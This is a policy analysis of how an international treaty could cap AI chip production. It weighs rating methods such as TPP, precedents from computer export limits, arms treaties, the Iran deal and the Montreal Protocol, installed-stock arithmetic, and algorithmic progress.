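Under American export rules, a chip's total processing performance (TPP) depends on the performance its maker advertises. Its performance density is TPP divided by die area, and Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the New Export Maze* (2024) reports that this means the area of the whole die. Switching off circuits lowers TPP but leaves the area unchanged, so both ratings fall, as they did for the H20.

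A production quota based only on advertised speed would be risky. An allowance equal to a million H100s would permit 6.68 million H20s. If their owners could restore the lost speed, they would have nearly seven times the arithmetic capacity the quota was meant to allow. Some of the unused circuits may be faulty or permanently disconnected, in which case nobody could restore them.

Rating the whole die would be safe but wasteful. The H100's rating would rise by 9%, to about 17,300. The cheaper H100, with 114 of its 144 arithmetic blocks switched on, would use as much allowance as a die with all 144 working, so makers would scrap many partly faulty dies instead of selling them.

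A compromise is to count every block unless the maker has permanently disconnected it, for example by burning out tiny fuses on the die. Makers would have to give laboratories the design of the disconnection and let them try to undo it. The same rule could apply to number formats and clock speeds, so that a limit on either would lower the chip's rating only if it were built into the silicon rather than set in replaceable firmware.

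### Performance added after the sale

Firmware updates can raise a chip's speed years after it leaves the factory. Users can also defeat limits on a chip's speed, as they eventually did with the limiter that Nvidia added to some graphics cards to slow cryptocurrency mining.

American export licensing already deals with later upgrades for machine tools. According to CustomsMobile, an exporter of their electronic controllers must describe any added boards or software that could take the device above the legal limit. The exporter must also say whether the device has been downgraded and, if so, whether it can be upgraded again. The 2026 rule on chips requires disclosure of past changes to the specifications, but not of possible future ones. A production treaty could easily adopt the machine-tool requirements.

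The quota would also have to treat two kinds of improvement differently. New software that makes better use of existing circuits leaves the peak rating unchanged and should use no allowance. A firmware update that raises the maximum clock speed or turns on more circuits increases the peak, and the increase should count against the maker's allowance. If a maker sped up a million H100s by 10%, its next allowance would shrink by 100,000 H100-equivalents.

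The charge could become very large. If a maker has produced the same total each year for five years and then releases an update that speeds up all of those chips by 10%, the charge would be half a year's allowance. That should deter most companies from releasing such an update, but the extra speed would already be in use by the time the charge applied, and a company leaving the business has no future allowance to lose.

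If outsiders break a limit on a chip's speed without the maker's help, it is harder to decide whose quota the extra speed should count against. Counting it against the maker's quota gives the maker a strong reason to make its limits permanent, but it also gives a competitor or a hostile government a reason to attack them. Rating each chip from the start at the highest speed its hardware can reach avoids the dispute, because breaking a firmware limit would then release only speed that had already been counted.

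## How earlier limits handled equipment that kept improving

A performance-weighted quota is meant to hold steady as chips improve, but its weights or total will eventually need revising. Governments have had to make similar revisions to limits on computers, missiles and centrifuges, because they wrote each limit in a unit that suited the equipment of the time and the equipment then changed. The limit on Japan's car exports had the same problem. Limits on refrigerant gases have lasted better, largely because gases don't improve the way equipment does.

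### Computer exports rated in MTOPS

From the early 1990s the United States rated computers for export in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a licence for any machine above a set rating. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how the limit rose. The table's figures from 1996 onward are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, where military buyers had lower limits until August 2000.

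| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | × 7.7 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | × 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | × 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | × 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | × 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | × 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | × 2.2 |

On average, the limit doubled every year for ten years. It had to rise to keep ordinary computers free of controls, because by 2004 a new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the threshold that defined a supercomputer in 1992.

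A limit on the speed of one machine gets stricter as technology improves, because it covers more ordinary products every year, so computer companies had to ask for revisions. A limit on the number of chips gets looser instead, because each chip can do more computing, and chipmakers would do best if it were never revised.

In 1997 Congress tried to slow increases in the threshold for computer exports. Exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer rated above the threshold to countries such as China, and the president had to justify any increase in a report, then wait six months before it could take effect. The increase announced in July 1999 took effect in February 2000, just as the Clinton administration announced the next one. That one took effect in mid-August, and the administration announced another about two weeks later.

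### What the auditors found

Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined several of these increases. Its main objection, in *Export Controls* (2000), was that the rules rated each machine separately, so buyers could link uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, although the limit was 28,000. A production quota mostly avoids this problem because it adds up everything a maker produces, but buyers could still combine chips below its cutoff.

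GAO also criticised the unit, MTOPS, because it depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored the time it took to fetch data from memory. In 1995, a government-commissioned study had concluded that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and company representatives found that computers' real performance differed from their ratings by a factor of two.

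The most damaging criticism was that officials couldn't say what military capability each increase gave away. A 1998 study for the government listed 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. The president's report on the August 2000 increase discussed only 22 uses. A computer of a given speed remains just as useful to a weapons designer after faster ones appear. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer.

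The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from an industry group whose members expected servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to be widely available by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted the ten companies named as producers in the president's report and found only one making such a server. Demand was also small. In 2001 exporters applied for just 16 licences for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000 MTOPS, and officials approved 15 of them.

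The Commerce Department replied that its review had been thorough. The State Department accepted some of the criticism but argued that clusters had made it impossible to control fast computers anyway. GAO responded by citing a Defense Department analysis that had concluded a cluster was less capable than a single fast machine. The evidence seems to favor GAO on that particular increase, though State was probably right that controls on single machines were losing their effect.

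The United States had also raised its limit alone, while other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that coordinates such controls, still had a limit of 28,000 MTOPS. They agreed to the higher figure in December 2002, and the United States adopted that decision a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). In a treaty on chip production, a country that revised its own limit first could set off a similar round of increases.

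### Adjusted Peak Performance

Officials had promised in *High Performance Computers* (2001), a chapter of an annual report on export controls, to review the limit every six months while they looked for a better measure. They replaced MTOPS in April 2006 with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT):

APP = 0.9 × (speed of vector processors) + 0.3 × (speed of other processors)

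Speeds are measured in trillions of 64-bit operations per second. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, which suits many scientific calculations. A machine that does 10 trillion operations per second is rated at 9 weighted teraflops (WT) if it uses vector processors and 3 WT if it doesn't. The first limit was 0.75 WT, or 2.5 trillion operations per second for a machine without vector processors.

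The Federal Register notice explains that MTOPS gave credit for operations on short numbers. Cheap processors had become good at these operations to handle sound and video, so MTOPS could overstate their scientific capability by up to a factor of two. It also understated the capability of vector supercomputers, which officials cared about most. Officials chose the two weights from benchmark results, as a rough average of how well each kind of machine performed.

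They had considered a simpler measure, counting processors, but GAO had found that the industry couldn't agree on what a processor was. They had also considered more complicated formulas that included memory or network speed, but these would have required more confidential data from makers.

The new unit was fairer, but the limit still had to rise. For example, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to increases in 2011 and 2015, which American officials adopted in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). By 2022 the limit was 29 WT, and large database servers were about to exceed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised it to 70 WT, which was meant to leave room for a few years' growth.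 From 2006 to 2023 the limit rose 93-fold, or about 31% a year.

The bureau expected the 2023 increase to leave the number of licence applications unchanged, because the limit was only keeping pace with the technology. Raising a limit this way may be reasonable when the rule is meant to preserve a lead over other countries, but a cap on total computing power that rose with the technology would not limit growth.

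APP also shows that a good correction can become outdated. Officials removed short numbers from the formula because these mattered little for the work they wanted to control, but AI developers later came to rely on them. Nvidia's Rubin does about as many 64-bit operations per second outside its matrix units as an H100, so the two chips would have almost the same APP on that basis, even though Rubin's TPP is almost nine times as high.

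### Missile launchers

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I interim agreement, which froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. A launcher was an underground silo or a tube on a submarine. The United States had 1,054 silos and 656 tubes. The Soviet Union could have about 1,600 silos and up to 950 tubes. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines under construction, so each country could count the other's launchers without sending inspectors.

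Satellites couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried. Both countries were developing missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets, and the agreement didn't limit them. By the late 1970s the United States had put Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each in 550 of its silos. The other 504 silos held missiles with one warhead each, so 1,054 launchers carried 2,154 warheads. At sea, 496 tubes held Poseidon missiles with about ten warheads each, or nearly 5,000 in all.

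American official estimates, which also include bombs and missiles on aircraft, put the US strategic force at about 5,700 warheads in 1972 and 9,200 in 1979. The Soviet force grew from about 2,500 to 5,000 over the same period. The freeze didn't cause this growth, since the United States had begun fitting multiple warheads in 1970, but it didn't limit the number of warheads either. The US total grew by about 7% a year and the Soviet total by about 10%, much more slowly than the speed of AI chips has grown.

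SALT I contained one limit on quality, which barred both sides from enlarging a silo by more than 15%. The Soviet Union nevertheless replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which was much heavier and carried up to six warheads. A chip treaty that limited package size would have the same weakness.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept counting launchers but added limits on what they could hold. Each side could have at most 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads, including no more than 820 on land. The treaty froze the number of warheads on existing types of land-based missile, and it allowed at most ten on a new land-based type and fourteen on a submarine missile. If all 1,200 launchers had been on submarines and every missile had carried fourteen warheads, each side would have had 16,800 warheads on these missiles. The real maximum was lower because many existing types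 carried fewer. A chip quota with a maximum speed per chip would work the same way.

The negotiators also had to deal with missiles that looked alike from outside. If a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever it held. Rating a chip at the highest speed its hardware can reach follows the same reasoning. The US Senate never approved SALT II, though both countries broadly observed it until 1986. The START I treaty of 1991 finally limited warheads as well as launchers. It allowed each side 6,000 warheads, counted using an agreed number for each type of missile.

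### Centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included limits on centrifuge models from the start. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate the isotope needed for reactor fuel or bombs. Iran had installed about 19,000. The deal let it keep 6,104, all of them IR-1s, its oldest model, and enrich uranium in only 5,060 of those for ten years.

Engineers measure a centrifuge's output in separative work units (SWU), which reflect how much uranium it separates and how thoroughly. The next table uses approximate outside estimates to show why the deal had to specify the centrifuge model.

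| Model | SWU per machine per year | SWU from 5,060 machines |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 0.9 | 4,600 |
| IR-2m | 4.5 | 23,000 |
| IR-6 | 6 | 30,000 |

If the deal had limited only the number of centrifuges, to 5,060, Iran could have raised its capacity more than sixfold by changing models. Negotiators could have set the limit in separative work units (SWU), which measure enrichment work, but they would have had to agree on the output of each machine, which depends on how well it runs. Because the deal permitted only one model, the IR-1, inspectors only had to recognise it and count the machines.

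The deal also slowed the development of better centrifuges. Iran could test advanced ones only singly or in small groups, and had to wait eight and a half years before testing 30 IR-6s together. The limit on group size mattered because a country can't rely on a new design until it has run many of the machines in sequence. The equivalent for chips would be a ban on production runs of new designs, a much harsher policy than a quota.

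These restrictions suited a single state-owned programme with a few centrifuge models. AI chips come from many competing companies, and freezing their designs would also prevent improvements in energy use and reliability. The ten-year limit did not last its full term, because the deal broke down for political reasons after the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began enriching with advanced centrifuges the next year.

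### Refrigerant gases

The closest model for a performance-weighted quota is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits gases that damage the ozone layer. It multiplies the tonnes of each gas by the gas's ozone-depleting potential. The refrigerant CFC-11 has a weight of 1, CFC-113 has 0.8, and halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, has 10. A country can therefore replace a tonne of one halon with more than a tonne of a lower-weighted halon, as long as the weighted total for that group of gases stays within the limit.

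Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty's original unit measured only ozone damage, so it couldn't account for their warming effect. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs by their global warming potential, or how much warming a tonne causes over a century compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide.

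Each tonne of HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon-dioxide equivalent, so 100 tonnes use 143,000 tonnes of allowance. Each tonne of HFC-32 counts as 675, so the same allowance would cover about 212 tonnes. A maker that wants to sell more refrigerant therefore has a reason to choose the gas that does less harm per tonne.

These weights are easier to maintain than chip ratings because every molecule of HFC-134a is the same. Scientists do revise their estimates, and the UN climate panel now gives HFC-134a a value of about 1,530. The treaty still uses 1,430, but the 7% difference does little harm. A chip's peak rating is also fixed once its hardware is, but its usefulness can change several-fold as developers learn to train with shorter numbers. New chips also come out every year or two and need their own ratings, while a treaty can list the important gases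 in a short table.

The Montreal Protocol has a good procedure for changing its limits on ozone-depleting gases. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. Members have used this procedure several times.

### Four ways to revise a chip cap

A chip cap needs the most revision if it limits the number of chips. The next table starts with a million chips, each equivalent to one H100, and shows deliveries after five years, in millions of H100-equivalents, at the two rates of improvement found earlier. The calculation assumes that all chips improve at the same steady rate.

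| Method | Speed per chip grows 1.38-fold a year | Speed per chip grows 1.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| Fixed schedule, cutting the number by 28% a year | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Expert panel that resets the number in year three | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Automatic index based on the previous year's chips | 1.4 | 1.6 |

#### Fixed schedule

A fixed schedule is the most predictable method. Under the Kigali Amendment, most rich countries must cut HFCs by 10% from their baseline by 2019, 40% by 2024 and 85% by 2036, so companies know decades ahead what they can sell. Chipmakers plan new designs and factories years in advance, so they would value the same certainty. Most lobbying would happen during the original negotiation, when nobody yet knows exactly which companies will gain.

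But the schedule depends on a forecast of how fast chips will improve. In the table, a schedule designed for the slower rate lets deliveries double if chips improve at the faster rate, and the opposite error would cut deliveries to less than half. A schedule works much better for a quota in TPP, because faster chips use more of the allowance and the forecast no longer matters much.

#### Expert panel

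Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend that an expert panel meet regularly to revise limits on the computing power used for training. They point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the Act's training threshold without the full approval of Parliament. They would guide the panel with broad tests of AI models and leave a wide safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The same kind of panel could revise a production cap.

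A panel can respond to changes that a formula doesn't account for, such as a new number format, but it needs information that mostly belongs to the companies it regulates. The advisory committee that studied MTOPS for the Commerce Department included representatives of companies whose products were subject to the controls. GAO asked for a panel of experts in 2000, but officials didn't replace MTOPS until 2006. In the meantime, they raised the MTOPS limit almost sevenfold.

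The outcome also depends on what happens when the panel can't agree. If the cap counts chips, the old number stays in force and computing power keeps growing. Companies that want a looser cap then only have to delay an agreement.

#### Automatic index

An index replaces the panel's judgement with a formula. The regulator could set this year's chip limit by dividing the target capacity by the average rating of last year's chips. If the target is a million H100-equivalents and last year's average chip was worth two H100s, makers may produce up to 500,000 chips. If they switch to chips worth three H100s, they deliver 1.5 million H100-equivalents this year, and next year's limit falls to about 333,000 chips.

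Because the index is always a year behind, deliveries exceed the target by one year's improvement, but the excess doesn't accumulate. The formula also encourages each company to build faster chips, because that company keeps this year's gain while every maker shares next year's cut. The regulator could fix this with a separate index for each company, but then it might as well rate each chip directly, which would also remove the delay. An index makes more sense for wafers, because inspectors can count them months before anyone can test the finished chips.

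#### Rolling technical threshold

John Moolenaar (2025), chairman of the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a different approach for exports in a letter to the commerce secretary. His "rolling technical threshold" would move with Chinese technology. American companies could sell China chips that are at most slightly better than the best chip it can make itself in commercial quantities. Officials would compare chips by TPP, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth, and intelligence agencies would assess China's abilities every year.

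Moolenaar rejected limits tied to American technology, such as allowing China the fourth-best American chip, because they rise whenever American companies improve their products. His threshold would have been fairly strict when he wrote. China's leading chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, has a TPP of about 12,000, while the limit American officials adopted in January 2026 is 21,000.

The threshold would still rise as Chinese chips improved, and the yearly assessment would attract lobbying. Nvidia and Chinese buyers would benefit if officials overestimated Huawei. China could also announce an impressive chip that it made only in small numbers, which is presumably why Moolenaar specified commercial-scale production. He would require at least medium confidence in the assessment, but outsiders couldn't easily check it if it relied on secret intelligence.

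He paired the threshold with a second limit to stop China from buying huge numbers of permitted chips. China's total computing power, including from chips it makes itself, would stay at or below 10% of America's. That could preserve an American lead, but if the American total doubled, the permitted Chinese total would double too. A worldwide production cap has no outside competitor to be measured against, and if it were tied to the industry's best chip, it would rise as chips improved.

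#### Combining them

The best arrangement is probably a total in TPP that follows a published schedule, with an expert panel that can change only the weights. Companies could then plan around the total and would have fewer panel decisions to influence. The panel could adopt the Montreal Protocol's voting rule so one country couldn't block a correction, though the United States and China might well insist on a veto.

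If they did, the treaty would need a strict default for anything the panel hadn't yet considered. For example, each operation in a new number format could count as much as a 16-bit operation until the panel agreed on a lower weight. Makers would have a reason to provide evidence quickly, and a deadlock would leave the cap too tight instead of too loose. But some harmless chips would use too much allowance while their makers waited for a decision.

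## From yearly output to installed computing capacity

A quota in TPP on a published schedule sets how much computing capacity chipmakers deliver each year. AI developers can use all the capacity delivered so far that still runs, and that total keeps growing for years after yearly deliveries stop rising.

### The stock equation

The installed stock is the total rated speed of the chips in service. At the end of year *t* it is:

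*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ + *P*ₜ − *R*ₜ

*K* is the stock of installed capacity, *P* is the capacity delivered during the year, and *R* is the capacity of the chips that owners retire that year. If every chip lasts exactly *L* years, this year's retirements equal the deliveries of *L* years ago, so the stock is the sum of the last *L* years' deliveries.

Suppose makers deliver 10 units a year and chips last five years. Starting from nothing, the stock reaches 10, 20, 30, 40 and then 50 units. It stays at 50 because from the sixth year 10 units retire as 10 arrive. If chips last *L* years and yearly output is constant at *Q*, the stock therefore reaches *L* × *Q*, however small it was when the cap began.

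### How much capacity exists

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier. Makers had shipped about 20 million chips, so the average chip had roughly the computing capacity of one H100. The capacity in operation at that time was smaller, at 16 million H100-equivalents if chips take three months to go from sale to service and 12 million if they take six.

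By the same figures, makers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. Total 8-bit capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which implies about 31 million by mid-2026, 19 million of them sold in that year. This calculation combines two sets of estimates, and Epoch AI's 90% ranges for individual chips mostly span a factor of about two. The totals also leave out smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

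New capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### How long AI chips stay in service

Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, its totals don't subtract retired chips, because retirements probably make little difference while sales grow so fast. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the last two years account for 84% of all sales to date. Under a cap on the FLOP/s produced each year, lifespan would matter much more, because the installed stock would eventually be twice as large if chips lasted six years instead of three.

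Some chips have lasted longer than six years. ornncompute's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft's cloud service announced it would retire its machines with Nvidia's K80, P100 and P40 chips in 2023, seven to nine years after the chips came out. It scheduled one series of V100 machines for retirement in 2025, about seven and a half years after launch. These periods run from each chip's launch, so machines that Microsoft bought later served for less time.

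The blogger Goedecke cites Google's claim that it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the business had never retired an A100 server. Both companies benefit if investors believe their hardware lasts. Amazon could also have replaced failed chips without retiring the servers that held them.

Investors argue about a related number, the years over which companies spread the cost of chips in their accounts. Amazon raised this from three years to four for its servers in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, expects large technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Alpine Macro, a research firm, considers such fears overstated. This dispute is mostly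 about the chips' value, but the stock equation depends only on when companies retire them, because a chip that has lost most of its resale value still computes at its original speed.

A cap would probably lead owners to keep chips longer. Owners often replace working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity and floor space, and under a cap they could buy fewer replacements. The five-year life in the example below may therefore be too short.

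### Five years under three caps

In the example, year 0 is the last year without a cap, and makers deliver one unit of capacity in it. From year 1, a treaty freezes either the number of chips, the number of wafers or the total FLOP/s at the year-0 level. Speed per chip grows 1.6-fold a year and speed per wafer 1.2-fold. Deliveries in years 1 to 5 are then:

- chips: 1.6 + 2.56 + 4.10 + 6.55 + 10.49 = 25.3
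- wafers: 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73 + 2.07 + 2.49 = 8.9
- FLOP/s: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5

The starting stock also includes older chips. If deliveries grew 2.5-fold a year before the cap, the stock at the end of year 0 is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + 0.026, or 1.65 units. This fits the estimates above, in which a stock of 31 million H100-equivalents is 1.63 times the latest year's deliveries. The stock in the table includes each year's new chips and excludes chips once they reach five years old.

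| End of year | Stock under chip cap | Stock under wafer cap | Stock under FLOP/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 25.3 | 8.9 | 5.0 |

In the first year, it hardly matters whether the cap counts chips, wafers or FLOP/s. By year 5, the stock of installed computing capacity has grown 15-fold under the chip cap, fivefold under the wafer cap and threefold under the FLOP/s cap. If one unit of capacity is 19 million H100-equivalents, the three stocks are about 480 million, 170 million and 95 million H100-equivalents. Without a cap, growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring the stock to about 3 billion, though Epoch AI doubts that spending can rise fast enough to sustain recent growth for long.

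After year 5 the stock keeps growing by 60% a year under the chip cap and by 20% under the wafer cap. Under the FLOP/s cap it stops growing in year 4, when the chips retiring each year begin to match the new ones.

#### Measured rates

The next table replaces the round numbers 1.6 and 1.2 with the growth rates of Nvidia's chips from the earlier sections.

| Period and number format | Growth per chip | Deliveries under chip cap, years 1–5 | Growth per wafer | Deliveries under wafer cap, years 1–5 |
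|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 to Rubin, 16-bit | × 1.47 | 18 | × 1.36 | 14 |
| H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | × 1.42 | 16 | × 1.19 | 9 |
| H100 to Rubin, 8-bit | × 1.72 | 34 | × 1.45 | 17 |

Since the H100, a wafer cap would have allowed about half as much computing capacity as a chip cap in either format. Over the longer period its advantage was smaller, because until the B200 each of these chips had only one large die. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, measured chip efficiency mainly as speed per unit of silicon area. It projected that efficiency would grow 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, deliveries under a wafer cap would total 13 units. The FLOP/s cap allows 5 units in every case, provided the treaty counts speed in the format developers use.

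Sales figures suggest that 1.6 is, if anything, low for the average chip at 8 bits. In Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, the number of AI chips that Nvidia and Google supplied rose 2.7-fold between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, while their capacity rose eightfold, so capacity per chip grew 1.7-fold a year. Across all the designers in the data, the number of chips rose by only 20% from the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, while capacity nearly tripled. A cap that froze the number of chips would have barely slowed the growth in capacity that year. The year was unusual because Nvidia's Blackwell chips were replacing the previous generation. Epoch AI has also since revised its figures for Google and Amazon.

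#### Service life and older chips

The next table shows the stock at the end of year 5 for three service lives, again with growth of 1.6-fold per chip and 1.2-fold per wafer.

| Service life | Chip cap | Wafer cap | FLOP/s cap | Final level under FLOP/s cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21.1 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 5 years | 25.3 | 8.9 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 8 years | 26.9 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 8 |

Service life makes little difference under the chip cap, because the newest chips provide most of the capacity. It makes the most difference under the FLOP/s cap, where each earlier year's deliveries add as much to the stock as the latest year's. The stock could therefore rise under a fixed yearly FLOP/s quota just because owners kept their chips longer. Negotiators who want a particular final stock should divide it by a cautiously long estimate of service life to get the yearly quota.

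How much the stock grows under a FLOP/s cap also depends on how fast deliveries grew before the cap. If they had grown 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the world would start with 2.6 units instead of 1.65, and the stock would only about double by the time it reached 5. Because the AI chip industry has grown so quickly, the current stock is far below what current output can sustain.

Freezing the stock itself would be much harsher. Deliveries would have to equal the capacity that owners retire, and few old chips are due for retirement yet. With a five-year life, makers could deliver only 2.6% of the year-0 amount in year 1, then 6%, 16% and 40% in the next three years, and the full amount again in year 5. The first two figures would be even lower in reality, because deliveries grew faster than 2.5-fold in 2023. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow enough production to replace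 ageing chips. If "replace" means capacity for capacity and the treaty allows no expansion, production would have to stop almost completely at first.

### Operations performed

The stock sets a limit on the amount of computing its owners can do:

operations performed = rated FLOP/s × seconds in use × utilisation

An H100 running all year at 40% of its dense 16-bit peak performs 989 trillion operations per second × 31.5 million seconds × 0.4, or about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. At that rate, 31 million H100-equivalents would perform about 3.9 × 10^29 operations in a year. The true total is probably lower, because some chips are not yet installed or sit idle, and many that serve users run well below 40%. Owners could therefore get more operations from a capped stock without buying new chips.

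Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The year's total would be enough for nearly 800 runs of that size. Newer models may well have used more. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If the chips were B200s running at 40% of their peak, that would have taken about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. The stock could do more than 300 such runs a year.

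### A yearly budget of operations

A treaty could limit operations directly. Suppose governments set a yearly budget of 3.9 × 10^29 operations, the amount calculated above. With only a FLOP/s cap, the stock would triple over the next four years, and the operations performed each year could triple too. The budget would hold that yearly total constant, so owners would have to leave most of the larger stock idle or stop buying chips they couldn't use. Better utilisation would only use up the budget sooner.

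Somebody would have to meter chips in use, which is much harder than inspecting a few factories. Five American companies held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, but metering would have to reach far more companies than those five. The other 29% came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 146,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation, so owners outside the five could carry out about 40 such runs at once.

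A meter also needs a unit, which could be the operations a chip performs or the hours it runs multiplied by its rated speed. The H100 in the earlier example ran at only 0.3% of its peak while generating text for a single user, so counting hours would record about 300 times as much use as counting operations. Hours are easier to check, since electricity use gives some evidence of them, and counting them would reward efficient use. Counting operations would be closer to the stated limit but would barely restrict this kind of inference.

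#### Training

Neither limit directly restricts the size of one training run, because a developer can combine the many chips that previously did other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, it would take almost three years to reach the total of 95 million that the FLOP/s cap eventually allows. Large training sites are growing too, and the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

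A production cap would therefore not slow the largest developers until they had taken a much larger share of the stock, unless the remaining owners refused to sell or rent to them. A budget that owners could trade would allow the same concentration. To limit single runs, a treaty needs a separate threshold like the one Scher and colleagues propose. The records kept for a budget would help inspectors enforce that threshold.

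A separate budget for training would require inspectors to tell training from inference. They can't do that with meters alone when a model learns by attempting tasks, because most of the chips are then generating text, as they do when serving users.

#### Inference

For inference, a production cap limits how many people and agents can use AI at once. Companies would ration access by price. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of computing power would make the most capable models more expensive and push everyday users to smaller, cheaper ones. By May 2026, the price of renting an AI chip had already risen by about 30% that year, with no cap in force.

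Under a yearly budget, operators could still run all their chips during busy hours and switch some off at night. The budget would limit total service over the year, and companies might drop low-value uses first. A company that used up its allowance by October would have to buy more from someone else or stop serving users until January, so regulators would probably have to divide the year into shorter periods.

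#### How quickly each limit works

A budget can take effect as soon as the meters work. Production limits take longer, because even a complete halt would leave 85% of the original capacity in service after three years if chips last five. But a budget leaves the hardware in place. If a budget kept two-thirds of a country's capacity idle and the country then left the treaty, it could triple its computing within days. Under a production cap without a budget, those chips would already be running, and the country would have to make more before it could expand.

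## How algorithmic progress loosens a hardware ceiling

A limit on chips, or even on operations, doesn't limit how much developers can achieve with each operation. They keep finding better ways to design models, choose training data and run training, so a given result takes less computing every year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, or software progress if they include better data.

### Effective compute

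Suppose a developer needed 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model last year and can match it this year with 3 × 10^24. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as the efficiency gain multiplied by the computing used for training. The same idea can be applied to the whole installed stock:

*E*ₜ = *K*ₜ × *g*^*t*

*K*ₜ is the installed stock, *g* is the yearly efficiency gain and *t* is the number of years since the base year. This is a simplification, because many chips run finished models instead of training new ones, and the efficiency of running models improves at its own rate.

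The table applies a gain of 3 to the stocks from the previous section's example, in which chips last five years, and sets effective compute in year 0 to 1.

| End of year | All production stops | FLOP/s cap | Chip cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 19 | 31 |
| 3 | 23 | 72 | 160 |
| 4 | 49 | 245 | 780 |
| 5 | 0 | 740 | 3,700 |

Even if factories stopped making AI chips altogether, effective compute would roughly triple in each of the first two years and keep growing until the last large batch of chips retired in year 5.

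To hold effective compute constant, the stock of AI chips would have to shrink by two-thirds every year. The world's 31 million H100-equivalents would fall to about 10 million after one year and 1.1 million after three. If production stopped, less than 2% of the stock would go out of service in the first year, so governments would also have to switch off or destroy about 20 million H100-equivalents of working hardware that year.

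### Estimates from past models

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predict standard collections of text. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

loss = *L*₀ + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

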